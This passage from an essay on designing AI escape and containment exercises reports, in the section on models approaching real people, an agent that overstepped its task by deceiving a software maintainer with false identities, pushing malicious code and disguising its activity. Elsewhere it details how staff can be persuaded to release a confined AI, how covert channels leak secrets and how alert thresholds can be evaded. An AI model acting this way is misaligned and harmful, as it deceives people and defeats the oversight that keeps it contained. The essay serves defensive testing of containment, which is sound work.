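The more employees already know how the defences work, the less an outside player adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each employee with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the design in a year, and the player has a 5 per cent chance. At a company where 200 employees have access, the chance of a leak is already about 63 per cent, and the player raises it to 65 per cent. At a company where only four have access, the player raises it from 2 per cent to about 7 per cent. The first company has little secrecy to protect and should brief its player fully. The second has more secrecy to protect, and might have the player read the documents at its offices and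 leave all notes there.

If a host refuses to brief anyone because a leak would be disastrous, it already knows, without running an exercise, that its containment depends on keeping the design secret. Petitcolas concludes from Kerckhoffs that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, all easy to replace. If the whole design is secret, the host can replace that secret only by building a new containment.

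### What an informed test stops measuring

An exercise in which the player is briefed on the containment doesn't show how hard the containment is to understand from inside. A player who knows the alert thresholds can also stay below them, so an escape that nobody notices may reflect the briefing more than the staff's alertness. The result is still relevant to a model that knows the thresholds.

When attackers know less about the defences, the host learns what an outsider can find out, and defenders get a chance to notice someone exploring. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a test in which the agency's red team had no prior knowledge of the target organisation's technology and started by searching public sources.

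In August 2026 CISA published the results of tests on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that one security team stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts and largely allowed the attack to continue. CISA eventually gained full control of the central system for accounts and permissions at both organisations, but at the first it did so only after the test resumed on the assumption that an attacker had already got in. A report that gave only the final outcome would have made the two look equally weak. These attackers were trying to break in, but a host could see the same difference between two teams watching for an escape.

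### Evidence from attacks on machine-learning defences

The best numbers on informed attackers come from tests of defences that protect AI models against inputs designed to make them fail. An early example of such an input was a photograph changed too slightly for a person to notice, which made an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers proposed many defences and often tested them with attacks that already existed. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack for it.

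*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommended that researchers assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and test it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, even though the developers had tried to run adaptive tests themselves. They also found that no single strategy would have worked against every defence, so each attack had to be adjusted to its target. Giving the player the design is therefore not enough if the player has no time to study it or can only run standard tools.

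The pattern continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences against attempts to make a model break its rules or follow instructions hidden in text it reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence, using both automated search and people, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

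This gap may not be due only to the later attackers' knowledge of the defences. They also searched harder and could try again whenever an attempt failed, and the study does not separate the effects of knowledge and effort. A defence that filters text also has little in common with a network perimeter. But a near-perfect record against unadapted attacks can be almost worthless in either setting, and a host with a clean record from a blind exercise should take that seriously.

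The AI agents in OpenAI's autumn 2026 tests were also informed players, but there was no matching set of blind agents, so nobody can tell how many flaws the informed agents would have missed without what OpenAI had given them.

### Informed red teams in military research

According to *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003), two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run over a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams (people playing the attackers) since April 1999. The experiments tested the security of computer systems, and the attackers were trying to do damage rather than escape.

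DPASA (Designing Protection and Adaptation into a Survivability Architecture) was one of the larger projects. *Effective Monitoring of a Survivable Distributed Networked Information System* (Rubel, Atighetchi and colleagues, 2008) traces it to a 2002 DARPA challenge to take an existing information system and show that it could survive "unconstrained attack by a nation state-level red team". The DPASA team worked on the Joint Battlespace Infosphere, a military system for sharing information. Sanders said in a keynote talk that the project lasted two and a half years, cost 11 million dollars and involved about 25 people.

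DARPA's *Organically Assured and Survivable Information Systems (OASIS) Demonstration and Validation (DEM/VAL) Program* (2002), a notice inviting bids for the red team's work, sets out what the attackers would know about the defences. One independent team would stay for the whole programme, and organisations that had won design contracts could not apply. During the design phase, the team would hold "White Board" sessions with the designers and look for single points of failure. It would also draw attack trees, diagrams that break an attack into alternative sequences of steps, and check how hard the branches were to carry out. At the end, it would mount a "prolonged, determined cyber attack" on the finished system.

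These attackers would have known the architecture very well, but the notice does not list source code or passwords among the things they were promised, so we can't call them fully informed. The notice is a plan written before the work began, so it does not show what the team eventually received or achieved. The "unconstrained" attack was also to have rules of engagement, which the red team would write with a blue team (the defenders).

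DARPA expected to pay the red team up to $650,000, about 6 per cent of the figure Sanders gives for the DPASA project, though that payment would also cover assessing competing designs. Most hosts of an escape exercise will spend less, but they can still copy the arrangement on a small scale by inviting the player to a design meeting months before play.

A drawback of this is that a player who helps to remove the weaknesses they can see will later attack a containment whose remaining weaknesses are mostly ones they missed. A second informed player who took no part in the design would help. Researchers who later tested protections for military software called it "cooperative red teaming" when an independent team attacked a system after receiving full knowledge of it. Drills at nuclear sites can similarly give mock attackers an insider's knowledge.

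### Running a blind stage before an informed one

A host that wants to test both what a player can discover and how well the design works against a player who knows it can run two stages. The blind stage should come first, because the player can't forget the documents after reading them. Before the informed stage, the player should draw a map of the defences as they understand them. The host can compare this map with the real design to see how much the player learned in the blind stage. If the map is right and the documents are wrong, the host has also found an error that an informed player might have trusted.

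The difference in escape time between the blind and informed stages measures how long the secrecy of the design delays this player. In the earlier example, the player would escape after 80 hours blind and 25 hours informed, so secrecy adds 55 hours. If the host stops the blind stage at 40 hours, before the player has escaped, it learns only that secrecy adds at least 15 hours.

That comparison assumes two equally skilled players, one for each stage. If the same person plays both, they enter the informed stage with 40 hours of experience and may escape in less than 25 more, which makes the documents look more useful than they are. Using different people avoids this, but their difference in skill can easily be larger than the effect the host wants to measure. Several players in each group would help, but most hosts won't recruit that many for this purpose alone. With only one or two players,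 the host should treat the hours as a rough estimate.

The possible outcomes still call for different responses.

| Blind stage | Informed stage | What the host should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Not needed for this route | Secrecy did not stop this player, and the route needs repair |
| No escape | Escape | The design has a flaw, and secrecy delayed its discovery |
| No escape | No escape | This player found no route even with the design, in the time allowed |

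The blind player's failure makes the middle outcome safe to accept only if the model is unlikely to know or discover the design and staff would notice its exploration in time. The host can test whether staff would notice by recording alerts separately in each stage. It usually has no good way to test how likely the model is to know or discover the design, so repairing the flaw is the better choice whenever it is practical.

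If the budget covers only 40 hours, an even split does not work well. It leaves 20 hours after the player receives the documents, and the player in the example needs 25, unless the blind stage has saved them some of the reading. Splitting the time into 10 blind hours and 30 informed hours would leave enough time to use the flaw and would still produce a first map and a few alerts. The host could also release the documents gradually as leg-ups, which help a stuck player reach later stages.

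If the exercise has to support a claim that the model cannot get out, the host should spend most of the available time on the informed stage, or all of it when time is very short. A longer blind stage makes sense when the host mainly wants to know whether its staff would notice a model exploring, and the host should then not tell the player the alert thresholds until that stage is over.

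## Whether the player may persuade or deceive staff

The imagined company's rules put the operator off limits. Under such rules, even a player who knows the whole design of the containment learns nothing about route A, in which the operator helps the player escape. Few people take a job expecting their employer to lie to them, so a host that wants evidence about its operator has to decide how much persuasion or deception to allow.

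The best-known attempt to test someone in the operator's position is a conversation game from 2002.

### The AI-box experiment

One person plays a confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who can release it. The game grew out of a dispute about whether people could safely keep a superhuman AI in a sealed machine and only talk to it. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, expected such an AI to persuade someone to release it. His opponents replied that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI in a private text chat and to pay any gatekeeper who refused to release him.

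Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July. The players agreed beforehand only to talk for at least two hours and to keep what they said secret. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that both gatekeepers let him out. McFadzean knew the result of the first game and still could not imagine anything an AI could say to change his mind.

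After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat it. The player may lie, and the usual ethics of argument do not apply. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including illogic, flat refusal and stepping out of character, but has to keep talking until the agreed time is up. The player may not offer money or make threats outside the fiction, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Afterwards, the two may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. There is no referee, and the gatekeeper has the final say in disputes.

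Yudkowsky chose these rules to test the strong claim that no words could persuade a person who had firmly decided to refuse. Bribes and tricks would have made the result harder to interpret. But each rule also excludes something that matters to a host judging containment.

| Rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper talks for at least the agreed time | Staff who end the conversation, which their instructions may require |
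| No real money, favours or threats | Bribery and blackmail |
| Only a knowing, voluntary release counts | Tricking someone into opening a file or connection that looks harmless |
| One gatekeeper, who has the authority to decide | A night janitor with a phone, or a release that needs several people |
| The player can skip over any delay the gatekeeper asks for | A waiting period between the decision and the release |
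| Both sides keep the conversation secret | Outside checks on why the gatekeeper gave in |

The rule about voluntary release makes the biggest difference. Under the AI-box protocol, a gatekeeper who grants the AI a limited internet connection has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously use that connection to escape. At the imagined company, where the escape condition is a marked string arriving on an outside server, the same decision could end the exercise. The AI-box rules also prevent the gatekeeper from asking a colleague or waiting until the next day to decide, which are good defences that an operator with doubts can normally use.

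### Later games

Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." The five games he played in total are too few to show that gatekeepers hold out once real money is at stake, though the gatekeeper who lost the first of these three has argued something like this, and says he had tried to be indifferent to the money himself. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, Yudkowsky would still have won both low-stakes games 30 per cent of the time.

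Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse other websites throughout. In 2013 another player, Tuxedage, objected to this in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and banned both. A commenter in the discussion thread *AI box experiment* objected that the new rules require only the gatekeeper to stay engaged, which leaves the player free to bore the gatekeeper.

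Tuxedage won one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and by the end of 2013 reported three wins and three losses. Straight after the game, SoundLogic was unsure about the decision to release the AI and, on reflection, no longer stood by it. Such second thoughts come too late if a release takes effect at once, so a host could require the operator to confirm any release the next day. A host cannot test this defence under the AI-box rules.

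In the more recent *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes starting the game certain of winning and giving in after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the two players lived together. A referee who disallows existing relationships would probably reject this result. Datawitch argues that an AI could know a person just as well from their old chat messages, which is plausible if the model can access them.

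### What the games are evidence of

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he did not want onlookers to read one and decide that they would have resisted that particular argument, and because he wanted both sides to play without fear of embarrassment. Datawitch agrees with the second reason and thinks the conversation would have gone differently if the players had expected to publish it.

The drawback is that outsiders have only the players' word for what happened. A commenter on Datawitch's post points out that a gatekeeper might pretend to give in so that people take AI risk more seriously, or might accept a bribe in private. Outsiders would learn little from either case about how an operator treats a real AI. Even if the gatekeeper was honestly persuaded, the host cannot train its staff to resist the argument that worked if it never learns what that argument was.

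Selective reporting makes this worse. Another commenter won as gatekeeper but did not write it up because the result seemed predictable. If players escape in 10 of 100 games, and people publish all 10 escapes but only 9 of the 90 failures, more than half of the published games will be escapes.

Critics also object that the gatekeeper knows that nothing dangerous will get out, and so has little reason to keep refusing. One critic offered to play gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000. Defenders answer that the game is harder for the player than the real situation would be for an AI, because the player is only human, has a few hours instead of months, and cannot win by a trick. Both sides describe real differences, which have opposite effects, but nobody has measured how large those effects are.

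Yudkowsky calls the results of his AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do undermine the excuse that staff don't need testing if they feel sure they could refuse, because at least three gatekeepers felt sure and lost. But the results can't be used to estimate how often an operator would give in, partly because the gatekeepers were not typical staff. In 2002 Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. His later opponents were, by his account, mostly curious and willing to pay.

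The commenter who worried about hidden bribes suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted third party read the log and report only a few facts about it. Something similar had happened after Tuxedage's win, when a reader of the logs confirmed that both sides had kept to the rules. In an escape exercise, the referee can do this every time, so that the players' personal remarks stay private and the host still learns what kind of request succeeded.

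### Models that approached real people

Since July 2026 it has been hard to assume that models never try to influence people, so an exercise that excludes staff may leave out something a model would try. In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation and made a sustained attempt to deceive a software maintainer.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions, all in ten of these runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*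 adds that one false account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for its independent review. The episode lasted 34.5 hours.

The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to other people. One recipient suspected malicious code and opened what they received only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

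The agents had internet access from the start, so this was not an escape from a sandbox. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping with an attack). Mistakes in some of the task instructions made the challenge look unsolvable by the intended means. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident shows that a model may turn to people without anyone suggesting it, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because most of the 19 actions were part of one line of activity by a single agent.

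The people a model could persuade or deceive may not all work for the host. In the imagined company, the player can fetch approved software from an internal store. If outside volunteers maintain some of that software, a model with any means of reaching them could try to get a malicious change into the store. The volunteers do not know that containment depends on them, and the company cannot authorise a player to deceive them, so it has to study that route without contacting anyone.

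### Whether a human player is persuasive enough

Even if the rules allow persuasion, the player may be worse at it than the model. The best evidence on this comes from experiments about politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

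In the first three of the four studies, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table gives shifts relative to a comparison group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
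|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not close the gap. In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant over the comparison group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

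The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much participants changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false.

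A human player therefore probably understates the risk from this channel wherever the model can send long messages quickly, though by how much is unclear. Nobody had instructed the participants to refuse, and people risk much less by changing their opinion of a policy than by breaking a rule at work. Hackenburg and colleagues also studied strangers, whereas an operator may talk to the same model every day for months. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect a host, because an operator needs to be persuaded only long enough to open a connection.

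The result about length and speed suggests that a host could change the containment itself by limiting the model to short messages with a delay between them. This would be somewhat less convenient, but it might remove much of the model's advantage and would make a human player a fairer substitute. If the host wants long messages, it can let the player paste in prepared text or use an AI assistant. The experimenters disabled pasting, which they acknowledge may have slowed their human persuaders.

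### Four ways to treat staff

The simplest option is to forbid the player from persuading or deceiving staff. This harms nobody, and it is reasonable where staff could not help the player escape. If the operator can only read the model's output on a separate screen and cannot copy anything or change a setting, persuading the operator achieves little. Before choosing this option, the host should list everyone the model can reach and what each person could do for it. The list is often longer than expected, because it includes anyone who acts on the model's work.

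Another option is to use consenting gatekeepers, who know that someone will try to persuade them. They can be employees or outside volunteers working from the operator's real instructions, and the control that releases the AI can be a dummy. But forewarned people are on guard. The AI-box gatekeeper also had only one job and could succeed by refusing everything, while real operators can't do their job that way. A better trial would give the gatekeeper 50 ordinary requests, most of them legitimate, hide the escape attempt among them, and count wrongly refused requests as mistakes too.

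Consent does not require telling people everything. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' research gave informed consent, and two review bodies approved it, although nobody told participants what kind of partner they had. A host could ask staff to agree to one deceptive approach within the next three months without naming the day. Most would probably stop watching for it after a week or two. Employees can find it hard to refuse a manager, so somebody outside their chain of command should collect the answers and keep refusals confidential. Those who agree may still be more confident, or more careful, than those who decline.

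The third option is to approach staff without any warning. This is the most realistic option and the hardest to justify. The host should take legal advice, limit the approach to its own employees, and allow only requests that would do no damage if granted. The player should use only information about the person that the model could obtain. One commenter on Tuxedage's post claims that strong AI-box players look for personal details and use them to break the gatekeeper emotionally. The host should forbid this tactic, even if a real model might use it, as well as threats and anything about the person's health, family or job.

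Someone should debrief each person on the same day, explain that the player had permission to deceive them, and say who will see the record. Reporting results by team instead of by name makes it harder for a manager to punish anyone. Trust may still suffer. An operator who fell for a fake request may treat the next real alarm as another test, or hesitate over a strange but legitimate instruction from the referee. An exercise that makes staff less willing to report problems weakens the containment.

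The AI-box games suggest that the harm can be personal too, even among volunteers. SoundLogic said that one tactic Tuxedage had held in reserve would have worked but left them "really seriously upset at you for a long time". Players can suffer as well. Losing left Yudkowsky "wrecked" for that day and the next. An exercise should let either side stop at any time without giving a reason, whereas the AI-box protocol makes the gatekeeper stay until the minimum time has passed.

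The remaining option is a white card, a referee's ruling that a step has succeeded without anyone carrying it out. It deceives nobody and can be used for steps that involve outsiders, such as the software maintainers, but it makes the player's persuasive skill irrelevant. It is the best default for most hosts, combined with a trial on consenting gatekeepers to find out how generous the ruling was. Approaching staff without warning is justified only when a decision depends on how they behave on an ordinary day and the host can't find that out more gently.

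### The white card in numbers

A player who wants to use a white card writes down whom they would approach, through which channel, and exactly what they would ask for. The referee checks that the model could reach this person and that the person could grant the request. If so, the referee grants it on the person's behalf, and the player continues with only that additional access. "The operator helps me" is too vague, because forwarding one file is a much smaller breach than handing over a password.

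The rest of the exercise shows whether the other defences hold once somebody has helped. To judge the whole route, the host also needs to estimate the chance that somebody would help. Suppose 20 people could grant the request, and each would independently comply with probability 0.05. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one complies is about 64 per cent. If the remaining defences would then stop the player half the time, the whole route succeeds about 32 per cent of the time.

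The referee could instead draw a random number and let the step succeed 64 per cent of the time. That would feel more realistic to the player, but the later defences would go untested in 36 per cent of exercises. It makes more sense to grant the card every time and do the multiplication afterwards.

The risk depends heavily on how many people can open the connection. With one operator, as at the imagined company, the chance that someone complies is 5 per cent. A host with 20 such people could reduce its risk more by taking that power away from 19 of them than by most kinds of training. Requiring two approvals also helps, but how much depends on who may give them. If any two of the 20 can approve, the chance that at least two comply is still 26 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if two named people must both approve.

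The 64 per cent also assumes that nobody raises the alarm. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of complying and a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. If the player approaches people one at a time and the first report ends the attempt, the chance of success falls to about 20 per cent. Approaching 200 people would barely raise it, because someone usually reports the player before anyone complies. A model that could write to all 20 at once might get someone to comply before anyone acted on a report, and its chance would stay close to 64 per cent. A host can therefore make success much less likely by making reports easy to file and quick to take effect, and by preventing the model from contacting many people at once.

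### Where the probability comes from

The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration. Hackenburg and colleagues' results cannot supply a real one, because changing an opinion or donating a few pence is not a breach of instructions. The AI-box games cannot supply one either. The most defensible source is the host's own evidence of how similar people respond to similar requests, such as records from earlier authorised tests of its staff or a trial with consenting gatekeepers. The request in the trial should match the one on the white card, because the rate at which people click on a link in an email is weak evidence of whether an operator would change a network setting.

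Small trials give only a very rough estimate of how often gatekeepers comply. If one gatekeeper in 20 complies, the estimate is 5 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. The chance that anybody in another group of 20 complies is about 3 per cent at the low end of that range, and at the high end it is almost certain that somebody will. Even a result of zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 14 per cent, which would mean a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the next 20 people complies.

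The host should therefore work with a range of estimates. If each of 20 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of complying, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will. If each has a 10 per cent chance, that rises to 88 per cent. Which figure is right doesn't matter if the remaining defences hold however many people comply. But if they fail as soon as anyone helps, the decision depends heavily on a number the host barely knows, and the host would do better to change the containment than to refine the estimate.

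### When people give the same answer

Colleagues share instructions, training and a manager, and a model can send them all the same message, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. In the table, the average stays at 5 per cent and only the correlation between people's answers changes.

| How the average of 5 per cent arises | Chance that at least one of 20 complies |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a separate 5 per cent chance | 64% |
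| Half the time everyone's chance is 9 per cent, otherwise 1 per cent | 52% |
| One time in ten everyone's chance is 50 per cent, otherwise zero | 10% |
| Either all 20 comply or none does | 5% |

Correlation makes it less likely that at least one person in a large group complies, so the figure that assumes independence is a cautious estimate for a route that needs only one helper. For a route that needs two named people to agree, correlation raises the risk. The chance that both comply is 0.25 per cent if they are independent, 2.5 per cent in the third row of the table, and 5 per cent in the last row, which is no better than relying on one person. Two operators who sit next to each other and had the same trainer may add much less protection than the host assumes. Choosing the second approver from another team, and having each decide before hearing the other's answer, should make their mistakes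 less alike.

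## Whether hidden technical channels count

The imagined company's rules also forbid covert channels, so the player may not use route B. Many hosts will want the same exclusion. But size matters as much here as it does for the marked file, so asking how much data a covert channel could carry is more useful than asking whether one exists.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. A customer who gets wrong answers can show them to the owner and demand compensation, but a leak usually leaves no trace.

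The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because it would rule out even harmless-looking requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The first is storage that the confined program can write to and an outside program can read. The second is legitimate output, such as the bill for the program's services, whose wording or amount could carry a few bits of information. The third is covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

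Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* applies the same rules to confined AI systems. A host could follow them by releasing a model's answers only on the hour, so that the reader can learn nothing from the delay before an answer. This could make the model nearly useless for some work, and Lampson acknowledged that enforcement might take a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting the channel's capacity, the amount of information it can carry in a given time.

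### Covert channels and side channels

Suppose two neighbours share a car and agree that leaving the driver's seat pushed right back means "I'll be away tomorrow". This is a covert channel, because the seat was not made for sending messages. It is also a storage channel, because one neighbour leaves the seat in a certain position and the other looks at it later. If they instead agree that returning the car before seven means yes and after seven means no, they are using a timing channel. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as conveying information by when something happens rather than what happens.

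Lampson kept storage separate from covert channels, but later US guidance treats storage and timing as two types of covert channel. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for developers and evaluators of secure government computers, adds that the two types do not differ fundamentally in theory. In practice, a timing channel needs a clock that both ends can consult.

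A side channel reveals information that nobody chose to send, just as the car's mileage shows roughly how far the last driver went. In an escape exercise, a covert channel usually carries information out of the containment, whereas a side channel can let the player learn something inside it, such as part of a password that another program is using. The company's ban on covert channels does not clearly cover a player who only observes. The rules should mention side channels separately so that the referee does not have to decide during play whether they are allowed.

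### Why hosts exclude them

Finding these channels takes skills that most penetration testers lack. The National Computer Security Center described analysing an operating system's source code as very labour-intensive, with few tools to make up for the shortage of qualified people. Preparation is also slow, because a player has to find a mechanism that both ends can reach, work out how to use it reliably, and deal with interference from everyone else on the machine. Even an expert who has the design documents may need more than three days.

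It is also unclear what should count as success. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so the player may have no fault to point to. Any system whose users share processors or memory has some covert channels, so a player who reports that one exists has told the host very little. The 1993 guide gives capacities of about 48 and 0.5 bits per second for two channels in the same operating system on the same model of computer.

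Some hosts may also prefer not to look because they expect the repair to be impractical. According to a Purdue University lecture, a 1975 paper by Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since the 1993 guide describes a later defence that made timing less precise for programs and slowed one system by only 5 or 6 per cent. Other channels are much more expensive to close, especially where the remedy is to stop sharing hardware.

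A host that excludes covert channels is unlikely to find out any other way about an escape route that depends on one. The guide warns that covert signalling often looks the same as ordinary activity in logs. Even when it can be identified, the logs do not show what left, because the sender can encrypt it first. The exclusion also leaves the host with no evidence on whether separate copies of a model can coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. A host that relies on those copies working independently should exclude covert channels only if it examines them some other way.

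### Setting a rate

The referee can bring these channels into scope by choosing a rate in bits per second and asking what could leave at that rate.

| Rate (bits per second) | A 256-bit key | A page of 3,000 characters | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 2.8 days | 2.5 million years |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 6.7 hours | 250,000 years |
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 2,500 years |
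| 1,000,000 | Almost instant | Almost instant | 3 months |

A host concerned only with theft of a terabyte-sized model can safely ignore channels that would be disastrous for a host concerned about keys.

A host can find its own limit by dividing the size of each secret by how long the secret stays useful. If the company replaces a 256-bit key every eight hours, a channel has to carry 256 bits in 28,800 seconds, or about 0.009 bits per second, to leak the whole key in time. For a terabyte that stays valuable for a year, the figure is about 250,000 bits per second. The limit for a key should be well below the calculated rate, because a thief who has 200 of the 256 bits has only 2⁵⁶ possibilities left to try, which is feasible with enough computers.

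A limit on the rate is not always sufficient, so the host should also limit the total number of bits. Some channels carry a fixed amount of information once and then disappear, and according to the 1993 guide, ordinary capacity calculations do not apply to them. If such a channel carries 300 bits, it can leak an entire 256-bit key, though only a negligible part of a terabyte of data.

### Small messages with large effects

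A credential is dangerous despite its small size because it can open a much faster connection. Someone who receives a password through a slow covert channel may be able to log in and copy files at normal speed, so the slow channel limits only the first four minutes of the theft. The password is much less useful if the receiver can't reach the system it opens, for example because the only login screen is inside the containment.

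Instructions can be even smaller if the sender and receiver shared nearly all the information beforehand. For example, if they have already agreed on 16 possible plans, the sender needs only four bits to choose one, which takes four seconds at 1 bit per second.

Hidden channels can also carry instructions inwards, which a host that thinks only about leaks will miss. The National Computer Security Center gives the example of an accounting program that prints cheques. A user not trusted with payments could covertly send input to malicious code hidden in the program and so influence which cheques it prints, without reading any secret. In a containment, the equivalent would be a model that receives directions from outside without triggering any check on outgoing data. A host worried about this should have the player try to receive a message as well as send one.

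### From fixed limits to the host's own

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), classes a covert channel's capacity as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also advises developers that, wherever possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

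These limits came from what terminals could do and what performance users would tolerate, so there is little reason to apply them to a containment. The 1993 guide says that the two lower figures are not based on any specific policy, and recommends analysing the threat in each setting. In one of its examples, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, which the guide regards as negligible. In the other example, a system generates 64-bit keys that last eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide proposes a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate it accepts for the images.

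The satellite example also shows how an average can mislead. Losing 0.2 per cent of the images is negligible only if they are all about equally valuable. An adversary who can choose which image to send, such as a model that can read the files in its environment, needs about three and a half minutes to send the most valuable one.

Current guidance sets no numerical limit for covert channels. Under the relevant control in NIST's catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, organisations are to identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum capacity. The control is not part of the low, moderate or high baseline, the standard sets of controls for systems of different importance, so an organisation can meet even the high baseline without looking for covert channels. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists optional additions, such as testing some channels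 to see which are exploitable and reducing their capacity to "organization-defined values". Another control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls for regular tests of whether information can leave, at a frequency the organisation chooses.

Leaving the number to the organisation is sensible, since the satellite operator and the key generator need very different limits. But a host then cannot claim to be safe just because it follows the guidance. It has to write down its limit and the reason for it, preferably before the player finds a channel, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit just above whatever the player achieved.

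### What noise does

Other activity on a machine interferes with a covert channel, which slows the channel down but rarely closes it. Lampson pointed out that a sender with any effect on the system, however small, can get a message through reliably by using a suitable code.

Shannon's theory of information gives the size of the loss. If each bit independently has a probability p of arriving wrong, the usable capacity per bit sent is

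1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The table applies this to a channel that sends one raw bit per second.

| Share of bits that arrive wrong | Usable bits per second | Shortest time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 10% | 0.53 | 8 minutes |
| 25% | 0.19 | 23 minutes |
| 40% | 0.03 | 2 hours 27 minutes |
| 50% | 0 | Never |

Real codes for short messages are less efficient, so actual times would be somewhat longer. Still, a channel that transmits two in five bits incorrectly could leak a key in an afternoon. A player who receives mostly garbled output may give up on a channel that a more patient adversary could use.

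A host can deliberately add noise by running background programs written for that purpose. The 1993 guide reports that these can reduce the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75 per cent, though they also slow down legitimate work. A 75 per cent reduction would stretch the four minutes to 17, which helps only if somebody is likely to notice the signalling in the extra 13 minutes.

Noise also varies with the time of day. An exercise held in office hours tests the channel while other staff are using the machines, but a model that runs continuously can wait until night, when the machines are quieter. The referee should measure the noise at the quietest time the model will be running, or at least ask the player to repeat the test one evening.

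### Two players who are supposed to be isolated

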